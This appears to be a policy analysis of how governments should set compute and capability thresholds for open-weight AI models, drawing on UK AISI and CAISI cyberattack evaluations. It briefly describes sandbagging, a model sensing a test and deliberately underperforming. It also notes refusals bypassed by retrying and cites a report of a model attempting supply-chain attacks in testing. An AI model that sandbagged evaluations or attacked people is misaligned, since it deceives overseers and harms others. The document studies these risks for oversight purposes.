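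Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Moonshot reports that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. With that gain, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need 4 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, just over a quarter of GPT-4's total. It scores 148 on Epoch's general index of capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5, which Epoch tentatively puts at 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Better algorithms probably don't explain the whole difference, since data and later training have improved too. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold, but a gain of 2.5 times in a year is fast for a threshold written into a statute.

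Distillation is a different kind of gap. A developer trains a new model, the student, on answers or other text generated by a strong model, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the training that produced it. This is ordinary practice. The South Korean company SK Telecom used stronger open models to generate some of the training data for its A.X K2, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling.

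Counting the compute used to generate the data, as the European recital does, does little to close this gap. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating a trillion tokens with Kimi K2 would take about 6.4 × 10^22 operations, or 2% of what Moonshot used to pre-train it. Nearly all of the computation behind the student's ability happened in the teacher's training run, possibly at another company. Adding the teacher's total to the student's would also be crude, because a few thousand examples from the teacher don't transfer everything it can do.

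Reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, can also improve a model's abilities more than the added compute would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If that range applied to DeepSeek-V3, it would perform like a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 operations, while its official total would rise only slightly.

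The compute used for this later training has also grown. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 trained to reason at length, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, about 40% more than the estimate for Kimi K2's pre-training. This growth weakens Heim and Koessler's case for leaving later training out of the count, though their case was reasonable in 2024. With open weights, someone else can also do the extra training after release, and no one adds up the total compute.

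A user can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer, either by reasoning through more steps or by making many attempts and keeping the best one. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the European nor the American threshold accounts for this. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute to answer. DeepSeek's results show a similar trade-off. V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute but achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger budget for thinking. Even then, it trails V4-Pro on knowledge and on the harder tasks that involve acting over many steps.

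*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of performance include the compute used at inference. That could work for a closed model, because its developer limits how long it can reason. An open-weight model has no inference compute to count before release, and afterwards each user decides how much to use.

Small specialised models are the hardest case for a general threshold. A model trained only on protein or genome sequences may be useful to someone designing a pathogen, yet it can be far smaller than a general-purpose chatbot. The 2023 order therefore set a biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one, which a model with 7 billion parameters would reach after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The lower threshold made sense, but it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A model trained on 40% biological sequences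 and 60% ordinary text could have much the same biological skill and be subject only to the general threshold.

### Harmless models above the threshold

The filter also selects models that pose little danger. A developer may use many operations because its methods are inefficient, or because the task is demanding but has no obvious connection with weapons. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, which generate video, each took more than 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold would also select an exact repeat today of Meta's 2024 training run for the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, but pass over Kimi K2.5. The Llama run took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, several times as many as more capable open models released since.

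Such an error is a small burden if the developer only has to send a short notice and let officials run some tests, but a much larger one if the developer has to hold back the release.

### How many models are above each threshold

The public counts are somewhat old. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) found at least 324 models of all kinds, not only biological, that were probably above 10^23. Epoch's list of models at or above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, only a few of them open-weight. Another 22 models were probably below that threshold, but Epoch couldn't rule them out. Many developers no longer publish the figures used in the formula, and Epoch's compute estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

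The first model Epoch put above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch forecast about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives similar median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. An office able to examine every model above 10^26 in 2025 would need many times the staff to do so by the end of the decade, unless the threshold rose. But a higher threshold would miss even more of the open-weight models that reach high performance with less compute.

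### Other first filters

Parameter count is even easier to establish than compute, since anyone can read it off the published files, but it has become less informative because developers now train models of a given size on far more data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. For mixture-of-experts models, a trigger based on parameter count would also have to specify whether it covers total or active parameters. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion active ones. Such a trigger would burden a small open-weight developer that only fine-tunes someone else's large model, while missing one that trains a compact model intensively from scratch.

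A revenue trigger, like the tiers in the FRONTIER Act, would exempt almost every small open-weight developer, however capable its model. A compute threshold also protects small companies to some extent, because computing operations cost money. Epoch estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, and infers from the company's comments that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A start-up that can pay for training on that scale can probably pay for some testing.

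The number of users shows how widely any harm might spread, and the AI Act lists it among the grounds on which the European Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk. Heim and Koessler reject user numbers as a first filter because nobody knows them before release. For open-weight models, nobody knows them afterwards either, because people run their copies privately. A small developer would have no registered users at release and might never have any.

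Downloads from a site such as Hugging Face are at least visible. A filter based on them would not apply to a small developer until its model became popular, and by then nobody could control the weights. Download counts are also a poor measure of danger, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly, while an attacker needs only one copy.

### If open-weight models fall below the line

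Heim and Koessler have a good answer to most of these complaints. They propose using compute only as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination, and basing restrictions on better evidence, such as capability tests. Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of compute thresholds, calls them shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. That is a strong objection to banning models based on their compute, but it is much weaker against testing them, because a harmless model selected by mistake can pass the tests and be released.

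The answer doesn't help with a dangerous model that the filter misses, because that model is never tested. This problem is serious for open-weight models if the threshold is 10^26. Every model in the table is at most a tenth of that level, and Kimi K3 is probably below it too. An American official who relied on 10^26 alone could therefore go through 2026 without examining any of the leading Chinese open-weight models. A threshold of 10^25 would probably select K3 and might select V4-Pro.

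Lowering the threshold is the simplest fix. A threshold of 2 × 10^24 would select all four models in the table, but also many others with nothing alarming about them, so it would be acceptable only if selection led to a brief screening. Even then, distillation and better algorithms would keep making the threshold less effective.

A better repair would be to keep the compute threshold for early warning and add a second filter based on what the finished model can do. Shortly before release, the developer or the government could run ordinary public benchmarks in coding, science and reasoning, which involve no dangerous questions. Any open-weight model that matched a closed model already known to be worrying would go on to full testing, whatever its compute. Officials will usually have such a closed model to compare against, because Epoch finds that the best open-weight models trail the closed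 frontier by about four months overall. Running these benchmarks takes far less effort than a weapons test and only has to happen before publication, so there is less reason here to share Heim and Koessler's doubts about using capability tests as a first filter, which were that such tests come late and take effort.

Officials also need some discretion to test a model that meets neither trigger. The AI Act lets the Commission designate models below 10^25. The British and American testing bodies wrote *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) without waiting for a compute trigger, while the release of the weights was still pending. Each year, officials could also test a sample of open-weight models from just below their threshold. If those models did about as well on the dangerous tasks as the ones above it, the threshold would be too high.

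## Turning "serious risk" into a capability threshold

Executive Order 14110 never specified when a risk became "serious", so two careful officials could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model met the order's definition. A capability threshold settles most such disputes in advance by tying "serious risk" to a score on a particular test. To set one, an official has to name the attacker and the harm, identify the step that currently stops that attacker, build a test of that step, and choose the score that triggers action.

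### From a phrase to a score

Suppose the attacker is a five-person ransomware gang and the harm is the closure of a dozen hospitals in one region for a week, which clearly endangers "public health or safety". The official's choice of attacker matters because a foreign intelligence service already employs people who can do what the gang can't. A model that made the attack possible for the gang might only save the service some time.

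The official then asks people who investigate ransomware why such gangs don't close a dozen hospitals now. Suppose they answer that the gang easily writes convincing emails, rents its malicious software and collects ransoms, but lacks exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to take over a machine. Hospitals install security updates about two weeks after a flaw becomes public, and nobody in the gang can write a working exploit that fast. The gang buys about two a year from illegal sellers. A test of how well the model writes fraudulent emails would therefore measure something the gang can already do.

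For the test, the official's staff collect 40 flaws in software that hospitals use, all published after the model's training ended so that it can't have memorised the answers. They set up vulnerable machines on an isolated network. Someone with the gang's modest skills operates the model on a budget the gang could afford. An exploit counts only if the operator gets it working within a week, which would leave the gang another week to use it before most hospitals had updated.

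If about 40 such flaws appear each year, a model that solves 8 of them would give the gang eight exploits a year, four times as many as it can buy. The official might set the threshold there. People will still dispute the exact number, but that dispute is about how many exploits a gang needs, and investigators can help more with that question than with the meaning of "serious".

If gangs later shut down hospitals with the help of models that had scored two or three, the official would have reason to think the test measured the wrong step or the threshold was too high.

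### Fixed and relative thresholds

Eight out of 40 is a fixed threshold because it depends only on what the model can do, whereas a relative threshold compares the model with other models. Participants in the August 2026 meetings described the administration's unpublished framework partly in relative terms, saying it covers state-of-the-art models. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and acknowledges that this is a moving benchmark.

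Relative thresholds have several advantages. Nobody has to predict which ability will turn out to be dangerous, and new abilities usually appear in the best models first. The number of models under review also stays roughly constant, which suits an office with a fixed staff.

The disadvantage of a relative rule is that its threshold rises as the best models improve. Suppose the rule covers any model that achieves at least 80% of the best model's score on the hospital test. In January the best model solves 12 flaws, so the rule covers models that solve 10 or more. A year later the best model solves 30, so the rule covers only models that solve 24 or more. A model that solves 12 now passes without review, although it is still just as useful to the gang and hospitals are no quicker to update.

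Open-weight models are especially likely to fall below a relative threshold because they usually trail the closed frontier. If the best closed model improved steadily from 12 to 30 over the year, an open-weight model six months behind would solve about 21 by the end of the year. That is far above the fixed threshold of 8 but below the relative threshold of 24. An official using the relative rule might never examine a leading open-weight model, even if each one was more dangerous than the closed model that first caused alarm. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* predicts that advanced cyber ability will not stay with a few American laboratories for long, partly because open alternatives keep improving.

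Fixed thresholds also go out of date because the world around the model changes. If hospitals began to install updates within three days, an exploit that took the model a week to write would usually arrive too late. A model that solved 8 flaws would then be much less dangerous, but the rule would still restrict it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give defenders an advantage if they use it to find and fix weaknesses. Today's cyber thresholds will become too strict if defenders do this, or too lax if hospitals instead connect more old equipment to their networks.

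The remedy is to keep the harm fixed and revise the score. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests putting a definition in statute and having an agency maintain a more detailed one that it can update. Congress could specify the kind of attacker and harm, and the agency could repeat the hospital survey every six months and adjust the time limit or the number of flaws.

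A fixed threshold is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous. A relative threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, as long as officials never treat a model as cleared because it falls below it. Officials would know they had relied on the relative threshold too much if the models used in real attacks were ones they had cleared as ordinary.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

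Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 requires the US Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Developers and researchers learn of the assessments "as appropriate".

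The sentence about the director most naturally refers to where the threshold lies. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also covering the decision on each model, and objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. A developer can't refuse the designation, though it can decline to hand over its model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA decides with "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

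The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that gave substantial help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, though it would have fitted the 2023 definition well. Even within cyber, the agencies will have to keep adding to the benchmark. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. A benchmark of computer break-in exercises could easily have missed that progress.

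There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. Realistic tasks may use unfixed flaws, so publishing them would help attackers. Published tasks also end up in training data, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them. The choice of tasks might reveal which attacks the NSA considers hardest to stop. The NSA has expertise that it could hardly use in the open, and according to VandeHei it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the leading models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would nonetheless give the lead to CAISI, whose parent agency houses the government's established model-testing work.

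The secrecy burdens developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that they may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public has had no chance to comment on the criteria. A closed developer can ask the government, but an open-weight developer may have no way to find out. Without knowing, it can't budget for a delay, decide how much testing to do, or stop training a skill that would push the model over the threshold.

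Outsiders also can't tell whether the threshold is any good. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who bet that the government was classifying the process to hide its failure to agree on anything better than 10^26 training operations. That seems unlikely, since the order calls for a test of abilities and a compute count would need no benchmark. But people without a clearance can't check this, or the several models that VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled back. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* recounts that five senators wrote to the administration in August to ask what standards determine that a model is a national-security risk.

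Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some detail should stay classified, and proposes a public screen based on compute or capability so that developers know whether they face review. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Both ideas are sensible, and the government could go a little further without revealing much. In the hospital example, it could publish the attacker, the harm and the step that stops the gang, and classify the 40 flaws and perhaps the passing score. A developer could then build a similar test and estimate how its model would perform on the government's.

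### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Leading developers began setting thresholds before the government did. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that every member firm has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that the thresholds are hard to set and test. These frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

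OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction. These thresholds are fixed, but "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical. By then the company was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite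 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its thresholds, and its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) shows how much the wording matters. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, which is a very different attacker from a lone amateur. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the scenario it feared more closely. Its threshold for AI research is whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant doubling the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, so in April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. The two can differ a lot, because researchers might work twice as fast and still have to wait for chips.

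For gpt-oss, OpenAI made the test harsher but kept the High level that it uses for closed models. But the same level has different consequences for the two kinds of model. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in 2025 despite its High rating for biological risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025), because a closed model can have filters and monitoring around it. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold once stronger safeguards were in place. An open-weight model can't rely on such safeguards, so a High rating should in practice mean that the developer doesn't release the weights. A government that copied only the thresholds would leave out the safeguards that determine whether a model past them can be released.

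### Why a score can mislead

Testers often get less out of a model than an attacker would. Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much, but leaving out such techniques can have a large effect. If a model has an independent 10% chance of exploiting a given flaw on each try, ten tries give it a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). On a test of 40 such flaws, a tester who allowed one try at each would expect the model to exploit 4, while the gang, allowing ten, would expect about 26.

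The usual protection is a margin of safety. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while models were still well short of the dangerous level. But the company found that its techniques couldn't predict performance confidently enough to set such a buffer, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

Tests also saturate, meaning models score too well for the test to tell them apart. Axios reported that OpenAI's score on one exercise, in which models hunt for hidden text in deliberately vulnerable systems, rose from 27% to 76% in three months of 2025. A very high score on an easy test proves little about real attacks, but the test can no longer rule out danger either, so officials have to depend on expert opinion. Anthropic reached this point in early 2026 with its threshold for AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below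 the threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Harder tasks help, but officials then have to work out the passing score again, because 8 out of 40 on harder flaws indicates a different level of capability.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. The machines in the hospital test have no patient records, no staff logging in and perhaps names like "target-07". A model that detected this could underperform, deliberately or because of something it learned in training, and its low score would look like a lack of skill. OpenAI put this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among its "Research Categories", which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as areas with limited understanding or inadequate tests. Testers can make the machines more realistic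 and see whether the score changes. If they have the weights, they can also briefly fine-tune the model on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score after a few examples would suggest that the model already had the skill.

Even an honest, well-elicited score comes from a laboratory test, which can exaggerate or understate the danger of a real attack. Nobody is watching the test network, whereas hospital staff may notice an intrusion and disconnect the machine. But a real gang would correct the model's mistakes and could choose the worst-defended of several hundred hospitals. Officials can reduce the error by comparing scores with what investigators later find in real attacks, but they will have few cases to compare for the first few years.

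### Where to put the cut-off

Because of these errors, a score gives only a probability that the model is dangerous. The cut-off should then depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model with a given score would really let the gang close the hospitals, *M* the cost of a miss (releasing a dangerous model) and *F* the cost of a false alarm (holding back a harmless one). If a justified delay counts as costless, holding the model back is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

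*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm delays a harmless model by a few months and costs $50 million. If the model is closed, a miss costs $200 million because the developer notices the attacks after some weeks and blocks the accounts. The official should hold the model back if *p* is above 50/250, or 20%. If the model is open-weight, the attacks continue until hospitals improve their defences, and a miss costs $950 million. The cut-off falls to 50/1,000, or 5%.

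Testers might judge that the scores correspond to the following probabilities.

| Score out of 40 | Chance that the model is dangerous | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2% | Release | Release |
| 4–7 | 8% | Release | Hold back |
| 8–11 | 25% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 12 or more | 60% | Hold back | Hold back |

The threshold should therefore be 8 for the closed model and 4 for the open-weight one. The two models are equally capable, and the thresholds differ only because a miss would do more harm with the open-weight model. The estimate of that harm should include only what the release adds, so it would be much smaller if an equally capable model were already available for download.

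Irreversible release also raises *p*. An official who clears a closed model can test it again when someone finds a better way to elicit its abilities. For an open-weight model, the official's estimate of *p* has to include abilities that anyone might elicit for as long as people use the model, so it is higher than an estimate based only on today's methods.

The calculation can also produce a higher cut-off for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards and release it a few months later. The developer of an open-weight model may have nothing comparable to add, so a mistaken hold could last for years. If that raised the cost of a false alarm to $500 million, the cut-off for the open-weight model would be 500/1,450, or about 34%, higher than the closed model's. The argument for a lower threshold therefore depends on officials correcting their false alarms, for example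 by setting a date by which they must test again or allow the release.

If a miss could cost $100 billion, the cut-off drops to about 0.05%, and no existing test can show that a capable model is that safe. An official who followed the formula literally would hold back almost every model. Two cut-offs are more practical, a low one that triggers further testing and a higher one that triggers a hold. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. It then ran more evaluations and concluded by 1 September that the model had reached that level.

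## Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks

AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested several leading open-weight models for their ability to attack computer systems. They use short tasks, exploit-development benchmarks and simulated networks. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so an official needs to know which test most closely resembles the step that currently stops the attacker.

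### Tasks, exploits and simulated networks

The short tasks are mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model searches for text hidden in a vulnerable system. AISI grades each of its 96 challenges by the experience a person would need, and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. Of those 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. These tasks are easy to repeat and show roughly what level of difficulty a model can handle, but they test each skill in isolation.

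An exploit-development benchmark starts from a known flaw and measures how far the model gets towards taking over the machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the fix for each flaw and can earn credit for up to 16 milestones, the last of which is running code of its choice. Software checks every milestone, so a model can't earn credit just by claiming success.

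This is close to the step that stops the ransomware gang in the hospital example. But V8 is a much harder target than most software, and Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. A model that fails on V8 might therefore still succeed on a hospital's booking system.

The simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

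### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. It gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of the 70 tasks. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

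Both models did worse on The Last Ones, where AISI generally gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at cyber tasks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because the next step is too hard or because the model can't sustain a long plan.

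AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, though this helps only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents on short tasks that both always solved. AISI rented the open-weight models from other providers, so actual costs may differ.

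Safeguards made little difference. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by trying again a few times.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. So governments can test an open-weight model before its weights are published, at least when the developer offers it as a service first. But the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the testers to a small set of tests.

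K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Because the score includes credit for intermediate milestones, K3 reached 32% without producing a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The leading US models produced full exploits for 20 of them on average.

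That gap had opened only recently. In the main version of the test that Lee and Brumley reported in May, none of the eight publicly available models produced a full exploit, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, produced 18. K3 in July was therefore roughly where the public models had been two months earlier, and well behind the best private one.

K3 came closer to the closed models on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average and completing the attack in one of ten runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for two earlier closed models on the same range, with the same limit of 100 million tokens.

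| Model | Weights | Released | Average step, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models in July | Closed | Various | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

By this measure K3 falls between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which would put it three to five months behind. An official who saw only the exploit results would have thought K3 much less dangerous than an official who saw only the range results. The exploit results matter more for the hospital gang, but K3's zero on V8 is only weak evidence that it can't exploit easier software.

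### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

By the end of the year, an open-weight model had reached the level that alarmed governments in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, with a closed model Anthropic released in June, using three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI published the results on 8 December, about a month after K3.1 Pro's weights became public, which was too late to inform any decision about the release.

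The easiest of the new ranges, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security advice. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes its protections, which include antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 runs and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 completed it in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average. In a harder version, where the model starts outside the network with no password, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Both failed all 12 of their attempts on the third range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route for an attacker.

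AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but ran K3.1 Pro as released. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, although Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The two models were about equally capable in the test, but only K3.1 Pro is available to everybody in the form that AISI tested.

Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. With three successes in ten, the cost per success would be about $140 if failed runs cost the same as successful ones, and more if they last longer, but either amount would be small for a ransomware gang.

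The December test didn't cover exploit development, which is the skill the hospital gang lacks. An official assessing that scenario would still have to run a test like ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro. The benchmark remains useful for open-weight models, though it no longer distinguishes between the best closed ones. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it.

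### What ten runs can establish

Suppose K3.1 Pro has a fixed chance of completing Doing Life on each run. Three successes in ten runs suggest a 30% chance, but quite different values could easily have produced the same result. A 95% confidence interval excludes the values that would make the result very unlikely. If the true chance were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about one time in 40, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. The interval for K3.1 Pro therefore runs from roughly 7% to 65%. For Mythos 5, which had two successes, it runs from 3% to 56%.

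These intervals overlap so much that the test can't show which model is better. Two models that each had a 25% chance of success would still finish with different numbers of successes in about four out of five such comparisons. The average step counts give slightly more information, because every run counts towards them, and they support AISI's word "comparably". They don't show that the models are equal, and AISI says it can't rule out modest differences.

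More runs would help. AISI would need about 300 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 20%. At $42 a run, the K3.1 Pro runs would cost less than $13,000, a small amount for a government deciding whether to oppose a release.

Officials seldom need to rank two similar models, though, and small samples can answer some other questions. K3's one success in ten attempts on The Last Ones proves that it can complete the attack, even though it is a very poor estimate of how often K3 would succeed, with a confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%.

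Extreme results are informative too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, which puts its success rate above roughly 73%. K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its runs, which puts its rate below roughly 27%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, although a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

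### CAISI's common scale

Models often take different tests, and a score of 40% on hard tasks may reflect more skill than 60% on easy ones. CAISI deals with this by using a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

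*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding at it. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

CAISI reports ability in points, like chess ratings, and every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Another 400 points raise those odds to 10 to 1, which is a chance of 10/11, or about 91%. The same 400 points raise a 10% chance to about 53%, but a 90% chance only to about 99%. A fixed gap in points therefore makes the largest difference to the chance of success on tasks that the weaker model sometimes solves but often fails.

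In May 2026 CAISI rated DeepSeek V4-Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4-Pro's, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time. These ratings cover mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning as well as cybersecurity. On the cybersecurity benchmark alone, a set of 285 hard challenges, CAISI put V4-Pro at 32% and GPT-5.5 at 71%. It ran V4-Pro on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

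The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability and that tasks differ only in difficulty. Kimi K3 fits these assumptions poorly, because it did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the range but produced no full exploits. Its cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, so CAISI gave it a wider interval than other models. Even that interval probably doesn't account for how differently K3 might have ranked on another kind of test.

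Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods assume. One difference is scale. An exam board may have thousands of students, whereas CAISI had 35 models when it rated V4-Pro.

The scale is useful for tracking progress across tests that change from year to year, but it would be a poor basis for a capability threshold. A model could gain 100 points by improving at skills that would not help the attacker in question.

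### How the lag depends on the measure

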